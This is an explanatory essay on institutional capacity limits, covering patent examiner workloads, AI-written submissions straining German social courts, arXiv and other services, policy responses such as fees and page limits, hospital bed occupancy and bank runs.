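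*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, makes lack of time a more convincing explanation. It compared patents that examiners issued in the year before a promotion with those from the year after. For patents on secondary features, such as a new way of taking a known drug, the share that Europe also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points. For patents on active ingredients, it fell by only 2.3 points, which could be chance in a sample of 162. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly, so they had less need of the hours they lost on promotion. In 2010 the office also gave every examiner two more hours per application, separately from any promotion, and the secondary patents issued afterwards were stronger.

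Together, the two studies show that cutting *L* to fit *C* lowers quality, by an amount that depends on the kind of case. They don't show how many hours are enough. The European and Japanese decisions are also an imperfect standard, since those offices make mistakes too.

### When load compounds and capacity doesn't

AI could increase *V* by making applications easier to write, and *L* by making them longer or harder to check. Naito argues that some institutions will then run out of capacity however many reviewers they hire. The argument applies to institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit, mistakes do serious harm, no mechanical test can establish the right answer, and people are accountable for errors. It does not apply to a hospital that uses AI to help its own doctors diagnose patients, because the hospital controls how many cases they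 see.

If load grows by a fixed percentage *g* each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load after *t* years is *W*₀(1 + *g*)^*t* and capacity is *C*₀(1 + *at*), where *a* is the yearly addition as a share of today's capacity. Load always overtakes capacity eventually. An office that uses half its capacity today and faces 30% annual growth in load runs out after 2.6 years if it doesn't hire. It lasts 3.9 years if it adds a tenth of today's capacity every year, and about 5.5 years if it adds a fifth.

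Doubling capacity at once delays overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years, if there is no other hiring. Even a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because the effect continues every year. If growth fell from 30% to 15% a year, the office with 2.6 years left without hiring would have about five.

Naito therefore favours limiting how many items each verified person may submit and capping reviewers' hours. The cap on hours protects the quality of review but doesn't shorten the queue. If demand keeps compounding, the share the office admits must shrink towards zero. Limiting the number of submissions also encourages people to put more into each one, which raises *L*.

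He calls *V* × *L* ≤ *C* an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions, and he has not measured the growth rates either. His main evidence on volume is a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. He acknowledges that these are one-time increases. He considers annual growth of 10–27% plausible while adoption spreads, but not established. He has no direct evidence of growth in *L*.

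This is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that growth never stops. If every author adopted AI, submitted 89% more and then levelled off, an office with twice the capacity it needs today would always have enough. The number of authors might no longer limit submissions if programs began submitting on their own. An institution deciding how many people to hire needs to know the level at which submissions will stop growing as much as how fast they are growing now.

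### Whether AI can make capacity compound too

The other premise is that capacity grows by a fixed amount. If reviewers also have AI, their capacity might grow by a percentage *h* each year, and load would overtake it only if load's growth rate, *g*, is larger than *h*. With load growing at 30% and capacity at 20%, the office with half its capacity free would take almost nine years to run out. If both grew at 30%, it would never run out.

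Naito replies that AI tools raise a reviewer's output by a limited factor and that someone must check the AI's work. The first point holds wherever a person must give each case real attention. If AI does everything except the last 36 minutes of a three-hour review, capacity can rise at most fivefold, enough to keep up with 30% annual growth in cases for about six years.

His second point is less convincing. An office can test an AI checker on a random sample instead of repeating all its work, and the sample needn't grow with the number of cases. By the 3/*n* rule, an office that finds no errors in 300 sampled decisions can put the error rate below about 1%, whether it makes 10,000 decisions a year or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 wrong decisions. The estimate also holds only while new submissions resemble the sample, and people will look for submissions that fool the checker.

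*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms from these reviews. An AI reviewer made 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, while a second human made 26%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

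On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviewers scored 21.0% and pairs of humans 3.1%. Five AI reviewers therefore provide much less than five independent opinions, and an error that one misses may get past the others. This would be a common-cause failure, like those on the grid. The study concluded that AI could complement human reviewers but should not replace them. Someone also has to filter out the incorrect criticisms, which takes some of the time saved.

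So capacity can compound for a while as tools improve. For it to keep pace with a growing load indefinitely, people would have to spend less and less time on each case, until most decisions had no real human review. Naito's conclusion holds for institutions that refuse to let that happen, as long as load keeps growing. His calculation doesn't apply to an institution that accepts sampled checks, but such an institution gives up the individual attention that *L* was supposed to measure.

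### Finding the limit from error rates

An institution can estimate its limit from records it may already keep. Naito proposes plotting the daily workload for each type of task against the rate of missed defects, wrong approvals and decisions later reversed. Managers then keep the workload safely below the point where errors begin to rise. The plot works like an injury risk curve, with cases per reviewer in place of impact speed.

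As described earlier, ordinary records omit errors that nobody notices, and a reversal may come years after the decision. Naito therefore recommends regular audits in which managers plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers miss 4% of planted errors at 15 or 20 cases a day, 5% at 25 and 12% at 30, the limit is probably between 20 and 25 cases a day.

Finding the precise workload at which reviewers start to miss more errors takes many planted errors. To have an 80% chance of telling a 12% miss rate from a 4% one with the usual statistical test, managers need roughly 180 planted errors at each workload. To tell 5% from 4%, they need nearly 7,000, so a small office will notice a steep rise in missed errors but not the start of a gradual one. Managers should also vary the workload deliberately, because the busiest days may bring unusual cases, and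 should repeat the audit when the cases or tools change.

The curve may not have a clear bend. In the patent data, grant rates rose at every promotion from grade 7 to grade 14, with no sign of a range in which examiners could lose time without harm. If other kinds of review work the same way, managers will have to decide how many errors they can accept and use the curve to find the corresponding workload.

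## What happened when AI-generated submissions arrived

Courts and public offices began receiving AI-written submissions soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects cases in which such submissions seem to have strained a government service. It defines flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI makes possible and that the service struggles to handle. In the capacity formula, *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, flooding raises *V*, *L* or both.

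A language model with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected, across 13 areas of government in 12 countries. Further model calls researched each service and criticised the results, and Schmitz decided which cases to keep. A case needed a specific way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that requests had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outsider who blamed AI for the change. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed. The last requirement was the hardest to meet because in most places nobody had publicly blamed AI.

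In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, then submitted it by hand. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see programs using government websites on their own. They describe the strain as moderate so far, with overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets but no collapse.

They do not claim that AI caused the increases. Demand for a service also depends on the economy and the law, only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. The percentages describe the sample, not government services in general. Officials can recognise a long, fluent letter as AI's work but not a short form that AI filled in, so the 87% may partly reflect what officials can notice.

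The study by Schmitz and colleagues is good evidence that many offices believe AI is adding to their work, but how much it adds has to be judged from the figures for each case. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. Such mistakes may not be independent, because officials read the same news and an understaffed office has a reason to prefer an outside cause.

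### German social courts

Germany's social courts rule on benefits, pensions and health insurance, and their figures are unusually detailed. Claimants can go to court for free and without a lawyer, and they don't pay the other side's costs if they lose. Anyone who can't wait a year or more for a judgment can file an urgent application for a provisional ruling.

Schmitz and colleagues report that caseload rose 55% at some of these courts in 2025. That figure covers only urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung (*KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche*, 2026). Ordinary claims there rose 9%, according to state justice ministry statistics (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026). The other figures below come from a news agency report (WNOZ, *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht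 Zahl der Sozialklagen*), one court's annual review (Sozialgericht Duisburg, *Pressebericht 2025*, 2026) and a legal publisher's article (Haufe, *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe*, 2026).

| Courts | Period | Urgent applications | Ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Germany | 2025 against 2024 | +47%, to almost 40,000 | +10%, to over 263,500 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2025 against 2024 | +55% | +9%, to 66,308 |
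| Duisburg | 2025 against 2024 | +53%, to 1,080 | +10%, to 9,770 |
| Lower Saxony | First half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | +106%, to 3,083 | +21%, to 14,120 |

The courts have coped with more cases than this before. North Rhine-Westphalia had 89,384 ordinary claims in 2018. Across Germany, new cases fell by about 182,000 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026). Duisburg's court had 12,051 new cases of all kinds in 2020 and 10,850 in 2025. But its number of full-time equivalent judges fell from 33.3 to 29.4, so new cases per full-time judge rose slightly, from 362 to 369. Between 2024 and 2025, new cases per judge rose by 21%, and about a third of that increase came from having fewer judges.

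Each case also takes longer to read. Hamburg's justice senator spoke of 80-page applications where a page or two would have been enough, according to taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden*. Judges must read every page, because social courts have to establish the facts themselves and the text may contain a valid claim. They also spend time looking for judgments that the AI invented.

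Urgent applications take priority, so ordinary claims wait. In Duisburg, judges issued 387 urgent rulings in 2025, up from 246, while their judgments on ordinary claims fell from 636 to 574. The average time for an ordinary claim fell from 14.8 months the year before to 13.65, but that average covers only finished cases, so it doesn't yet include claims that judges have put off.

In the state of Hesse, new cases of both kinds rose from 17,067 to 20,330 in 2025, while the number of judges' posts stayed at 82. The backlog grew by only 2% because the judges completed 8% more cases than in 2024, according to *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) by the state's higher social court, the Hessisches Landessozialgericht. In the first quarter of 2026, new cases were 46% above the same quarter of 2025, and urgent applications made up 23% of them, compared with 15% in 2025.

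AI isn't the only possible cause of the rise. The Hessian court also blames a weak economy and the rising cost of living. In Duisburg, a regional authority changed how it approves assistants for disabled children in nurseries, which led to more urgent applications. *Mehr Verfahren, weniger (Wo)manpower* (Sozialgericht Aachen, 2025) reports that urgent applications at the Aachen court had already risen by 21% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. Cases across the state were still falling then. A reform of basic income support may bring more disputes, but it took effect only in July 2026, after most of the rise.

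None of these explanations easily accounts for urgent applications doubling in Lower Saxony within a year. Judges in several states also describe the same long texts from people without lawyers. AI probably caused much of the increase, but nobody has measured how much.

### People claiming what they are owed

For some claimants, AI is the only help they can get. In the taz interview *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen*, Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, said that easier access to the courts was also a success. One claimant had asked 25 lawyers to take his case, and all refused. There are 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag (2026). The Duisburg court says people also use AI to overcome language barriers.

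Many claims in these courts succeed at least in part. Sozialgericht Detmold reports that 33.8% did in 2025, down from 37.07% the year before. An ordinary claim there takes more than a year and a half, so most of these began before the surge and are little evidence of how AI-written claims fare. Hesse's justice minister calls the success rate of AI-written urgent applications "extremely low". Fuchsloch says that some people who file them gain benefits or avoid a cut, but not the majority.

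New applications can help people even when they lower the overall success rate. Suppose a court used to receive 1,000 urgent applications a year and 160 succeeded. It now receives 1,500, and only 5% of the additional ones succeed. The overall success rate has dropped from 16% to about 12%, but 25 more people get the rent or care they were entitled to. The other 475 applications delay ordinary claims, and the people waiting on those claims may be just as poor.

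Bad advice can also hurt the people who rely on it. Neue Richter*innenvereinigung describes chatbot advice that sends people to court before they have applied to the job centre, or leaves out that they must register as unemployed to receive unemployment benefit. Some claimants then ignore the court's requests for documents because they leave the whole case to the chatbot.

Governments also save money when eligible people don't claim benefits. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, and that some governments knowingly keep procedures burdensome. If AI helps more eligible people apply, those budgets will be too small because they never covered everyone who is entitled. The shortfall would be a funding problem, and it would be wrong to treat the applicants as abusing the service.

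### Papers, patents and other requests

arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried two kinds of limit. In 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review and position papers that had not passed peer review, citing a surge that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026, according to Naito, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. The first rule moves the work of checking to journals and conferences. The second allows 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers write, so the total can still climb if many people each submit a little more. Mathematics submissions from January to August 2026 were 33.5% higher than a year earlier.

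Journals may respond to a surge in submissions by rejecting more papers without review. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated this for business schools and found that academics who did not yet have permanent posts lost the most. They need publications by a deadline and compete for a fixed number of places.

Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. A few large filers may account for most of the increase, since thousands of inventors probably would not all have changed their habits in the same month. Examiners' workload may also grow less than the number of applications. Applicants have three years to request an examination and must pay for it, so applications that nobody thinks are worth the fee never reach an examiner.

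In Australia, the federal government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Opposition politicians called its plans undemocratic. The government's explanation deserves more suspicion than a judge's would, because a government has its own reasons to want fewer requests.

People who maintain open-source software have had trouble with AI-written security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that each report took up three or four of the seven people on the project's security team. Only about 5% of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability, and about 20% were AI-written nonsense. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obviously written by AI, and curl's cash rewards may have attracted many of them. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

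Apple has a similar problem with apps. *KI-Klagen überlasten Gerichte*, an article on a German technology site, reports that just under 500 staff handle about 378,000 submissions a week, and compares this with the load on the courts. If the staff reviewed every submission themselves in a 40-hour week, they would have about three minutes for each.

### Fees, caps, forms and staff

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures. They introduced AI tools in 25% of cases, made access harder in 17% and redesigned part of the service in 15%. Schmitz and colleagues think these responses have worked, but did not measure their success.

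| Response | How soon it can start | Effect on the load | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Quickly, if the law allows it | Fewer requests, but not shorter ones | People without spare cash |
| Cap per person | Quickly, if the office knows who is applying | Fewer requests, which may become longer | People with several genuine disputes |
| Identity check | Slowly, unless digital identity already exists | Makes caps enforceable | People without documents or internet access |
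| Structured form or page limit | Months to years | Less time per request | People whose case doesn't fit the form |
| AI triage | Small trials quickly, wider use slowly | Less reading time | People whose main point the tool misses |
| More staff | Slowly, because of training | More review time | Nobody, but taxpayers pay |

The presidents of Germany's higher social courts want a fee of €15 for each urgent application. Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that Saxony proposed the fee and Hesse supported it, but the state justice ministers could not agree on it in November 2026. They asked a working group for proposals by February. Any fee would need a federal law. Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026) reports that VdK objects to the fee because access to the law must not depend on money, and wants more staff and better technology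 instead.

VdK's objection is strong because how much a fee deters people depends partly on how much cash they have. Suppose one claimant has a 5% chance of winning €1,000. Her expected gain is €50, so a €15 fee is worth paying even though her application will probably fail. Another may have an excellent case but no money. A single adult on basic income support receives €563 a month, so the fee is most of a day's income. Refunding the fee to those who win would be fairer, but they would still need to find €15 first.

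Page limits look more promising for these courts. Holger Lange, head of VdK's legal department, suggests them in Bindra's *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* and points out that European courts already have them. A limit reduces reading time directly, and AI can shorten a text as easily as lengthen it. Someone might leave out an important fact to stay within the limit, but a social court has to investigate the facts anyway. Saxony's justice minister rejects a page limit and prefers rules on how people structure their submissions.

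Baden-Württemberg is developing an AI assistant to organise and summarise long submissions for judges, and selected social courts will begin testing it in 2027. A person must still decide each case. The Neue Richter*innenvereinigung proposes assisted digital filing, in which claimants get help with their application before it reaches a judge. This could reduce mistaken applications and reading time without turning anyone away, but it would require staff.

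Per-person caps on submissions need reliable identities, because otherwise anyone can get around them by opening more accounts. Rate limits on trading programs have the same weakness. Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing digital identity systems before a surge begins. An office without such a system may resort to cruder methods. Japanese authorities blocked some comments on a public consultation by IP address, which can also shut out other people who share the connection.

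### A price for length and complexity

Naito proposes charging for the review time that a submission is likely to use, without judging its content. An office would count features such as pages, patent claims and cited documents, and divide each count by the median for similar submissions, preferably from before AI was common. If every feature has equal weight, the score is

*S* = max(1, *x*₁) × max(1, *x*₂) × … × max(1, *x*ₙ),

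where each *x* is one of these ratios. A patent application with three times the median number of claims and twice the median length scores 6. One at or below the median on everything scores 1. A short text can't offset an enormous number of claims, because no ratio counts as less than 1.

Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue, up to an allowance for each person. Anyone who exceeds the allowance, or whose submission scores above a threshold, must first wait at an office that checks identity. If the threshold is 2 and the base wait is two hours, the sender of the application that scores 6 must wait six hours. Naito uses waiting time rather than a fee because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have each day.

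Patent offices already charge for some of these features. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim beyond 15 and each page beyond 35. When it raised claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, applications have grown longer. Naito therefore combines several features into a score, although he expects AI to get better at rewriting submissions to keep it low.

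Naito acknowledges that waiting would be hardest on disabled people, people in remote places and applicants from poor countries. Rich firms could hire others to wait for them. In his example, a submission worth 10,000 to its sender requires twice the base waiting time, and each hour of waiting costs 30. The base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter that submission.

Long submissions can also be necessary. A person with several illnesses has more medical reports to submit than a healthy one, so a social court that used this score could make the sickest claimants wait longest. Naito offers the waiting scheme only to show that his requirements can be met together, and doesn't recommend it as it stands. He suggests that journals and private platforms first try the less burdensome parts, including limits per person and the score.

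### Whether friction can hold

Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, limits and other friction to contain most surges, as they did after earlier changes in technology. They worry more about who will be shut out by this friction, which is often the only remedy once a surge has begun because redesigning a service can take years.

Naito expects that any response will only delay overload if it doesn't slow the growth in load. When he simulated an office that combines a limit per person with his score, overload came a median of three years later than with extra staff alone. This advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to beat the score within about six years. These results depend on the growth rates he assumed.

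Both papers favour verified identities and per-person limits. In Naito's own simulation, a limit on submissions keeps the load within capacity for all 30 years, provided each submission takes no longer to review than before. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the load will keep growing, and the answer probably differs between institutions.

A social court hears challenges to decisions that authorities have made, so the number of claims is limited, although the limit may be far above what the court can handle. A page limit would also cap the length of each claim. The number of patent applications and research papers has no such limit, because a program can always write another. Schmitz and colleagues are therefore more likely to be right about benefits, and Naito about patents and journals. A benefits authority can also reduce the load on the courts by making fewer wrong decisions,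 which wouldn't prevent anyone from bringing a claim.

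## Whether institutions have stable tolerance limits

Designing from a tolerance limit works on roads partly because of four properties of the human body. The body changes little over decades, and it is similar enough from person to person that Swedish planners can use German crash data. Its limit is measured in the same units as the hazard, so an engineer can compare the force of a crash directly with the force a rib can bear. The limit also doesn't depend on belief, since a leg breaks at the same force whatever anyone expects.

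Institutions have these properties to very different degrees. A power line comes closest to the body.

| | Changes little over decades | Similar from place to place | Same units as the hazard | Independent of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power line | Yes, though the equipment around it changes | Yes, for the same wire in similar weather | Yes, current | Yes |
| Hospital ward | No, because staff, patients and treatments change | No, size and specialty matter | Partly, because occupancy counts beds and not care | Mostly |
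| Court | No, because posts and procedures change | Only for similar cases | Yes for hours of work, no for a count of cases | Mostly |
| Bank | No, because interest rates and depositors change | No, loans and depositors differ | Yes, money | No |

In Germany's social courts, both the number of judges and the number of cases each one decides have changed noticeably within a few years, so an estimate of how many cases a court can handle soon goes out of date. Belief affects courts mainly through their load, because people decide whether to sue partly by their chances of winning, but it doesn't change how many hours the judges have. After the power line, a bank has the most closely matched units for load and limit, since withdrawals and reserves are both measured in money, but its limit depends heavily on what people believe.

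### Hospital occupancy and deaths

Hospitals have been measured more thoroughly than most institutions. They usually measure load by bed occupancy, the share of available beds with a patient in them, and a common rule is to keep it below 85%. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* reports that Britain's National Audit Office recommended this target, but that average occupancy reached 90.6% in 2019. If 85% were a limit like the heat rating of a wire, the average hospital would have been over it.

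The rule rests on little evidence. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* describes its origins as "lost in the mists of time and folklore". People usually justify the rule with a computer simulation by Bagust and colleagues of one pool of 200 medical beds. The simulation assumed an artificially small difference between summer and winter. Patients began to have trouble getting a bed immediately when occupancy reached 80–85%, and crises appeared at around 90%.

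The result depends on the size of the pool, because random ups and downs in arrivals matter less when there are many beds. A formula called Erlang B, first developed for telephone exchanges, gives the share of patients that a unit with *c* beds must turn away:

*B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) ÷ Σ (*a*^*k* / *k*!), added up from *k* = 0 to *k* = *c*.

Here *a* is the average number of beds that patients would fill if the unit had room for everyone, so average occupancy is *a*(1 − *B*)/*c*. A unit with 200 beds turns away about 0.1% of patients at 83% occupancy, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%. A 50-bed unit turns away 1% at about 75% occupancy, and a 10-bed unit does so at about 44%. At 85% occupancy, a 10-bed intensive care unit would turn away about a third of its patients, while a pool of 200 medical beds would turn away less than 1%.

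*A Model to Compare International Hospital Bed Numbers* calls the 85% bed occupancy rule an "urban myth" that roughly fits whole hospitals only if they have more than 1,000 beds. A day surgery unit can run close to 100% because it schedules its patients' arrivals. Sweden's guidelines also set a higher target for planned care (95%) than for unplanned care (85%), according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*.

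*The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* found that English hospitals with occupancy 5 percentage points higher had 1.1% more deaths than otherwise expected. The result was only weakly significant, and the study found no link with emergency readmissions. It also estimates 685 extra inpatient deaths a year, but it applies the 1.1% to 62,300 admissions rather than to deaths. Because most patients survive, the true number would be far smaller.

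*The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* grouped COVID patients in intensive care in England by how full the ventilator beds were on the day they arrived. Compared with patients who arrived when 45–85% of the beds were full, those who arrived at lower occupancy had 0.83 times the odds of dying, and those who arrived at higher occupancy had 1.23 times the odds, after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. These results suggest that risk rises across the whole range of occupancy, although three broad bands can't distinguish a steady rise from two sudden jumps.

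The Swiss evidence looks more like a threshold. In *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*, estimated 40-day survival was 81.5% when intensive care was half full and 81.0% when it was 70% full, then fell to 78.2% at 80%. Because hospitals had opened extra beds, a threshold of 70% of all available beds corresponds to about 85% of certified beds.

Other researchers have put the tipping point for deaths at 92.5%. *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* instead gave each of 102 Swiss hospitals its own threshold, the level of utilization it exceeded on its busiest 15% of days. This allows for differences between hospitals, but it can't show where the danger begins, because even a half-empty hospital would exceed its threshold on 15% of days.

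The evidence suggests that risk rises with hospital occupancy, probably more steeply when a hospital is nearly full, but it doesn't support one threshold for all hospitals. Nobody has run a prospective controlled study, and busy hospitals may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how ill their patients are. Occupancy is also a poor proxy for load, because twenty recovering patients fill as many beds as twenty critically ill ones but need much less of the nurses' time.

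### A bank's limit depends on what depositors expect

Banks lend money for years but let depositors withdraw at any time. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed why this arrangement is useful and why it leaves even a healthy bank open to a run. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through an example with 100 people who deposit $1 each.

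The bank invests the $100 in loans that return $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank ends them after one. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after a year. Suppose 25 people turn out to need their money then. The bank ends $32 of its loans to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, so each of the 75 people who wait gets about $1.81. Since that is more than $1.28, everyone who can wait does.

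Now suppose people expect 60 withdrawals after the first year. The bank would have to pay out $76.80, and the remaining $23.20 of loans would grow to $46.40, or $1.16 for each of the 40 who wait. Anyone who believes this forecast is better off taking $1.28 now, and so is everyone else who believes it. If a fraction *f* of depositors withdraw early, each person who waits gets

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*) dollars,

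which falls below $1.28 once *f* passes 56.25%. At 79 withdrawals, the bank has nothing left.

The loans are identical in both cases, and only the forecast differs. Diamond points out that even a newspaper story that many depositors know to be false could start a run, because they may expect others to act on it. The bank is exposed to runs because it promises more than $1 to depositors who withdraw early. Paying them only $1 would remove the danger, but then depositors would gain nothing over making the loans themselves.

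Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in two days. It had bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss and wanted to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its first review of the failure, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

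AIER, an American economic research institute, published an objection that most bank runs differ from the kind Diamond and Dybvig describe. On an older view, depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes them. Silicon Valley Bank largely fits that view. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that the bank's unrealised losses exceeded its capital and that 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to worry.

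But the losses alone don't explain when the run happened. An independent review for the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the run. Those weaknesses made a run possible, and the announcement of 8 March gave each depositor a reason to expect the others to withdraw. Many depositors were companies backed by venture capital, so they probably had similar information and advisers. Diamond notes that varied depositors protect a bank only if they don't all watch the same news source.

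The review's consultants found no evidence that social media, which many people blamed for the speed of the run, had started or accelerated it, as 96% of the discussion came after failure was already inevitable. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) describes a political dispute over the review. The Federal Reserve had not yet published it in full, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said it appeared to "rewrite history". Whatever spread the alarm, the bank's ability to survive changed within a day, far faster than anyone could have measured it.

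### The case against fixed limits

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes an organisation as working within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives staff more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work. Rasmussen thought both pressures keep moving the organisation away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

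A well-designed system has several defences, and losing one usually causes no accident, so nobody may notice the loss. A ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and in Rasmussen's analysis people in different parts of the business had separately created the conditions for the accident. They had added heavy equipment, let too many passengers aboard, put the crew under time pressure and changed how the ship docked. Each decision made sense to the person who took it. The risk each person could safely take depended on what the others had already done, so no one could have measured a safe limit for one department and relied on it.

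Rasmussen also warned that a wider safety margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it. If a hospital adds beds to bring occupancy down to 85%, managers under pressure to treat more patients may fill them. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced this drift in a computer simulation. The simulation had the pressures built into it, so it shows that the theory is coherent but not how often real organisations drift.

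Silicon Valley Bank moved its tolerance limit on paper. In April 2022, its improved model projected a $35 billion cash shortfall under 30 days of stress, according to PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed*. The Federal Reserve found that the bank had failed its internal stress tests and had changed its assumptions in ways that reduced the measured risk without fully addressing the underlying risk.

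David Woods, who studies how people keep complex systems running, is more interested in what organisations do when they reach a limit. He calls the ability to stretch beyond that limit "graceful extensibility". Its opposite is brittleness, where a system collapses suddenly when events exceed what it can handle. Woods assumes that resources are finite and change never stops, so every organisation will sometimes run short. Its survival then depends on what it can rearrange and on help from others. On this view, what happens just beyond an organisation's capacity matters most, and a single number for capacity leaves it out.

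English hospitals made much more room for COVID patients in the spring of 2020 by opening extra beds and postponing routine operations. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* found that ordinary beds reached 100% of this expanded capacity on only ten of 11,851 hospital-days (one hospital on one day). A planner who had compared the expected number of COVID patients with the usual number of free beds would have predicted much worse overcrowding.

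Hospitals also change the task. *Associations between in-hospital bed occupancy and unplanned 72-h revisits* follows earlier work by the same researchers, which found that emergency patients were less likely to be admitted when the hospital was full. The patients sent home may or may not have needed a bed. Either way, occupancy can stay below 100% while the hospital admits a smaller share of the patients who come to it. Rushed patent examiners did something similar when they granted more applications in less time.

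### Limits that hold anyway

Some limits remain however cleverly an organisation adapts. *Slack Is Needed to Solve the Shortage of Nurses* gives the example of a doctor or nurse who is scheduled to see patients from 8 a.m. until noon. She finishes at 1 p.m., after spending 30 minutes of the morning waiting for patients. Her 4.5 hours of work look like 112.5% of her capacity if it is measured by the four scheduled hours, but they are only 90% of the five hours she was there. She stayed within her capacity by taking an hour from the rest of her day.

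That kind of stretching soon runs out. Suppose a court's judges go from 40 to 50 hours a week. The court immediately gains 25% more capacity, but it can hardly repeat the increase. If its load grows by 30% a year, the gain lasts about ten months. Training new judges takes much longer than that. In addition to a law degree, a German judge has to pass two state examinations, with about two years of practical training between them. The court can hire qualified lawyers, but another office or firm then loses them.

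Institutions can also have fixed limits on time and cash. British public authorities generally have 20 working days to answer a freedom-of-information request, however many they receive. A bank that can't pay a depositor today has failed, even if its loans will be worth a lot in two years.

A bank can borrow to pay withdrawals that exceed its cash, but only if it has prepared to do so. The Federal Reserve lends to banks through its discount window, and the review found that Silicon Valley Bank was not operationally ready to use it. This supports Woods's view that the capacity to stretch matters, but it also supports his critics, because a bank can't use capacity that takes a week to arrange during a run that lasts two days.

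Most of the disagreement is about how much time the organisation has to add capacity. During a single shift, a ward has only the nurses who turned up, but it can borrow staff from elsewhere within a month and train more over several years. A useful limit should therefore specify a period, such as "200 cases this week with the present staff". A planner can then compare how fast the load might grow with how fast the organisation can add capacity.

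Adaptation can add capacity without making all of it equally safe. Opening surge beds postponed the point at which hospitals ran out, but the English ventilator study, which included those beds in its totals, still found that patients did worse when the beds were nearly full. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the disease and its treatment were changing over the same months.

Defenders of institutional limits can also point out that the human body has no sharp limit, so road designers have to choose an acceptable risk on a gradual curve. A hospital could do the same with its own curve. This is a good answer to the objection that institutional limits are blurred, but not to Rasmussen's objection that they move. The Swiss survival curve describes COVID patients during a pandemic, and a new treatment or a shortage of nurses could shift it within weeks.

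### Four kinds of limit

Whether a limit is worth designing from depends largely on what sets it. The periods in the table are rough judgments based on the cases above.

| Kind of limit | Examples | What changes it | How long a measurement stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The heat a wire can take, the number of ventilators | Replacement, new equipment, new control settings | Decades for a wire, until the next refit for a ward |
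| Staffing | Hours judges need for each case, patients per nurse | Hiring, illness, better tools, harder cases | Months, or a year or two at most |
| Legal | Deadlines, rights to a hearing | A new law or court ruling | Until the rule changes, which is usually years |
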